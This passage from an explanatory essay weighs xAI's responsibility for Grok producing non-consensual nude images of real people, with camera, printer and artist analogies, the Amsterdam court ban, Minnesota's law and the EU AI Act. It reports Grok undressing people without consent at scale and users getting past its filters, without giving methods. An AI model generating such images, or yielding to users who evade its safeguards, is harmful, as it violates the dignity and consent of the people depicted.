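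The company also contributed much of the content. The user chose the victim and the kind of picture, but Grok produced the picture, including a body that the photograph did not show. In the autocomplete case, the German judges held Google responsible for the suggestions as its own content, even though it had only put together two words that users had typed.

Profit is weaker evidence of fault. Every camera maker earns something from customers who misuse cameras, and nobody blames it for that alone. Profit counts for more when a company knowingly earns money from the misuse itself. Virginia alleges that the company did this when it limited image generation to subscribers, because the abuse continued and now brought in revenue. The defendants told the Amsterdam court that requiring subscriptions prevented anonymous image generation on Grok's X account. Both accounts could be true. A subscription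 helps the police find an offender, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless edit from an abusive one. Internal emails may eventually show why the company imposed the limit.

### A camera, a printer and an artist

Comparisons with older trades can help to show how much a toolmaker adds to a customer's plan.

| | What the customer supplies | What the maker adds | Can the maker refuse the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
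| Camera company | The scene and the decision to photograph it | Nothing specific to this picture | No, the camera is already sold |
| Printer working to order | A finished picture | Copies of it | Yes, after looking at it |
| Commissioned artist | A photo and a description | A new picture | Yes |
| xAI, through Grok | A photo and a short request | A new picture, sometimes published on X | Yes, through training and filters |

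Meta is now using the camera comparison. In November 2026, facing a case in Amsterdam over covert photographs, it said that their spread was not the fault of its AI glasses, according to Drimble's *Meta noemt kort geding in Amsterdam onzin* (2026). That is a better argument than xAI's, because a camera records what is in front of the lens and does not invent a naked body. (A company can still be at fault for making a camera too easy to hide.)

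A printer has more opportunity to stop a wrong because he handles the job. English law gives him a defense to libel if he took reasonable care and had no reason to think he was helping to publish one. A printer who could see that the job was a naked picture of somebody's neighbor would have a hard time claiming ignorance. Even so, he would only be copying a picture the customer had already made.

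The closest comparison to Grok is an artist. If a man brings a painter a photograph of his neighbor and asks for a nude of her, and the painter obliges, both have wronged her. Almost every portrait painter could truthfully say "I paint only according to requests," but that would not excuse painting the nude.

xAI could reply that a painter thinks about each commission, while no employee sees the requests that users send to Grok. That is a real difference. But the company resembles the owner of a studio with thousands of painters, who never sees most of the orders and instead writes the list of jobs to refuse. He is less to blame for a single bad picture than a painter who knew what she was doing, and more to blame for a bad list, because every painter follows it.

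### Users who defeat the safeguards

The company's case is strongest against users who deliberately get past serious safeguards. Suppose the man gives the painter a forged letter in which his neighbor agrees to the portrait. The painter asked for consent and he deceived her, so most of the blame is his. Similarly, a company that has tested its filters, stops ordinary requests and quickly repairs the gaps it finds has done most of what anyone could ask. If a user then works hard to defeat the filters, the result is due more to his determination than to the company's carelessness. xAI says that Harwood did this, and if it proves this, it will have a strong claim against him.

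xAI's lawyers made a general version of this argument in Amsterdam. A "100% guarantee" is impossible, they said, because malicious users keep finding new ways around security measures, as IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes* reports. They are right about the technology. No known filter stops every determined user without also blocking many innocent ones.

But the argument excuses the company only for what users did when they worked aggressively to defeat its safeguards. It is hard to believe that such users made most of the 3 million images in January, at 190 a minute. The Reuters reporters had warned Grok that there was no consent, so they weren't deceiving it about that either. A company that describes all the abuse as evasion is also excusing its failure to stop the abuse that was easiest to prevent.

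The Amsterdam judge looked at what Grok did. Both sides agreed that Grok should not undress real people without their consent or make abuse images of children, but they disagreed over whether the company was doing enough to prevent it. The judge noted that the company claimed to have made it impossible for Grok to generate abuse images of children, while also arguing that nobody could guarantee this. Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that had sued, showed that on March 9 it could still get Grok to make a video of a real person undressing, with no check on consent.

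On March 26 the court banned such images of people in the Netherlands, along with sexual images of children, and barred X from offering Grok for as long as it breaks the ban. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Tech Policy Press notes that the duty to stop applies whether or not the company shares liability with its users. The order is interim and does not finally decide who is to blame.

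Minnesota's law is stricter, and xAI has better arguments against it. Since August 1, 2026, a provider can owe up to $500,000 each time someone uses its service to "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, even if the provider took precautions. Suppose 100,000 people in the state make abusive requests and a company's filter stops 99.9 percent of them. The 100 that get through could cost the company $50 million. If the filter stopped only half, the company could owe up to $25 billion, so companies still have a reason to take precautions. But a careful company might reasonably decide to remove the feature for everyone, including people with harmless uses for it.

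The law's definitions are also broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that they could cover somebody who edits a photo of himself, and xAI gives the example of a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version but says the final one fails to balance free speech against the rights of victims. These are good reasons to rewrite the law so that it applies only when consent is missing and gives credit for reasonable precautions, but they don't show that a company that takes few precautions should owe nothing. Judge Donovan Frank has twice refused to suspend the law, most recently on September 4, but has not yet ruled on whether it is constitutional.

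The European Union has also banned AI tools that undress people. The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January, and by March EU governments had proposed the ban, as The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines* reports. An amendment that took effect in July added it to the EU's AI Act. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act's bans generally apply to companies that supply a forbidden system as well as to people who use it, so a supplier can't escape them by blaming its customers. They are easiest to apply to an app that only undresses people. Grok is a general image editor that can also make ordinary edits, such as removing strangers from holiday photos, so much will depend on which precautions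 regulators expect.
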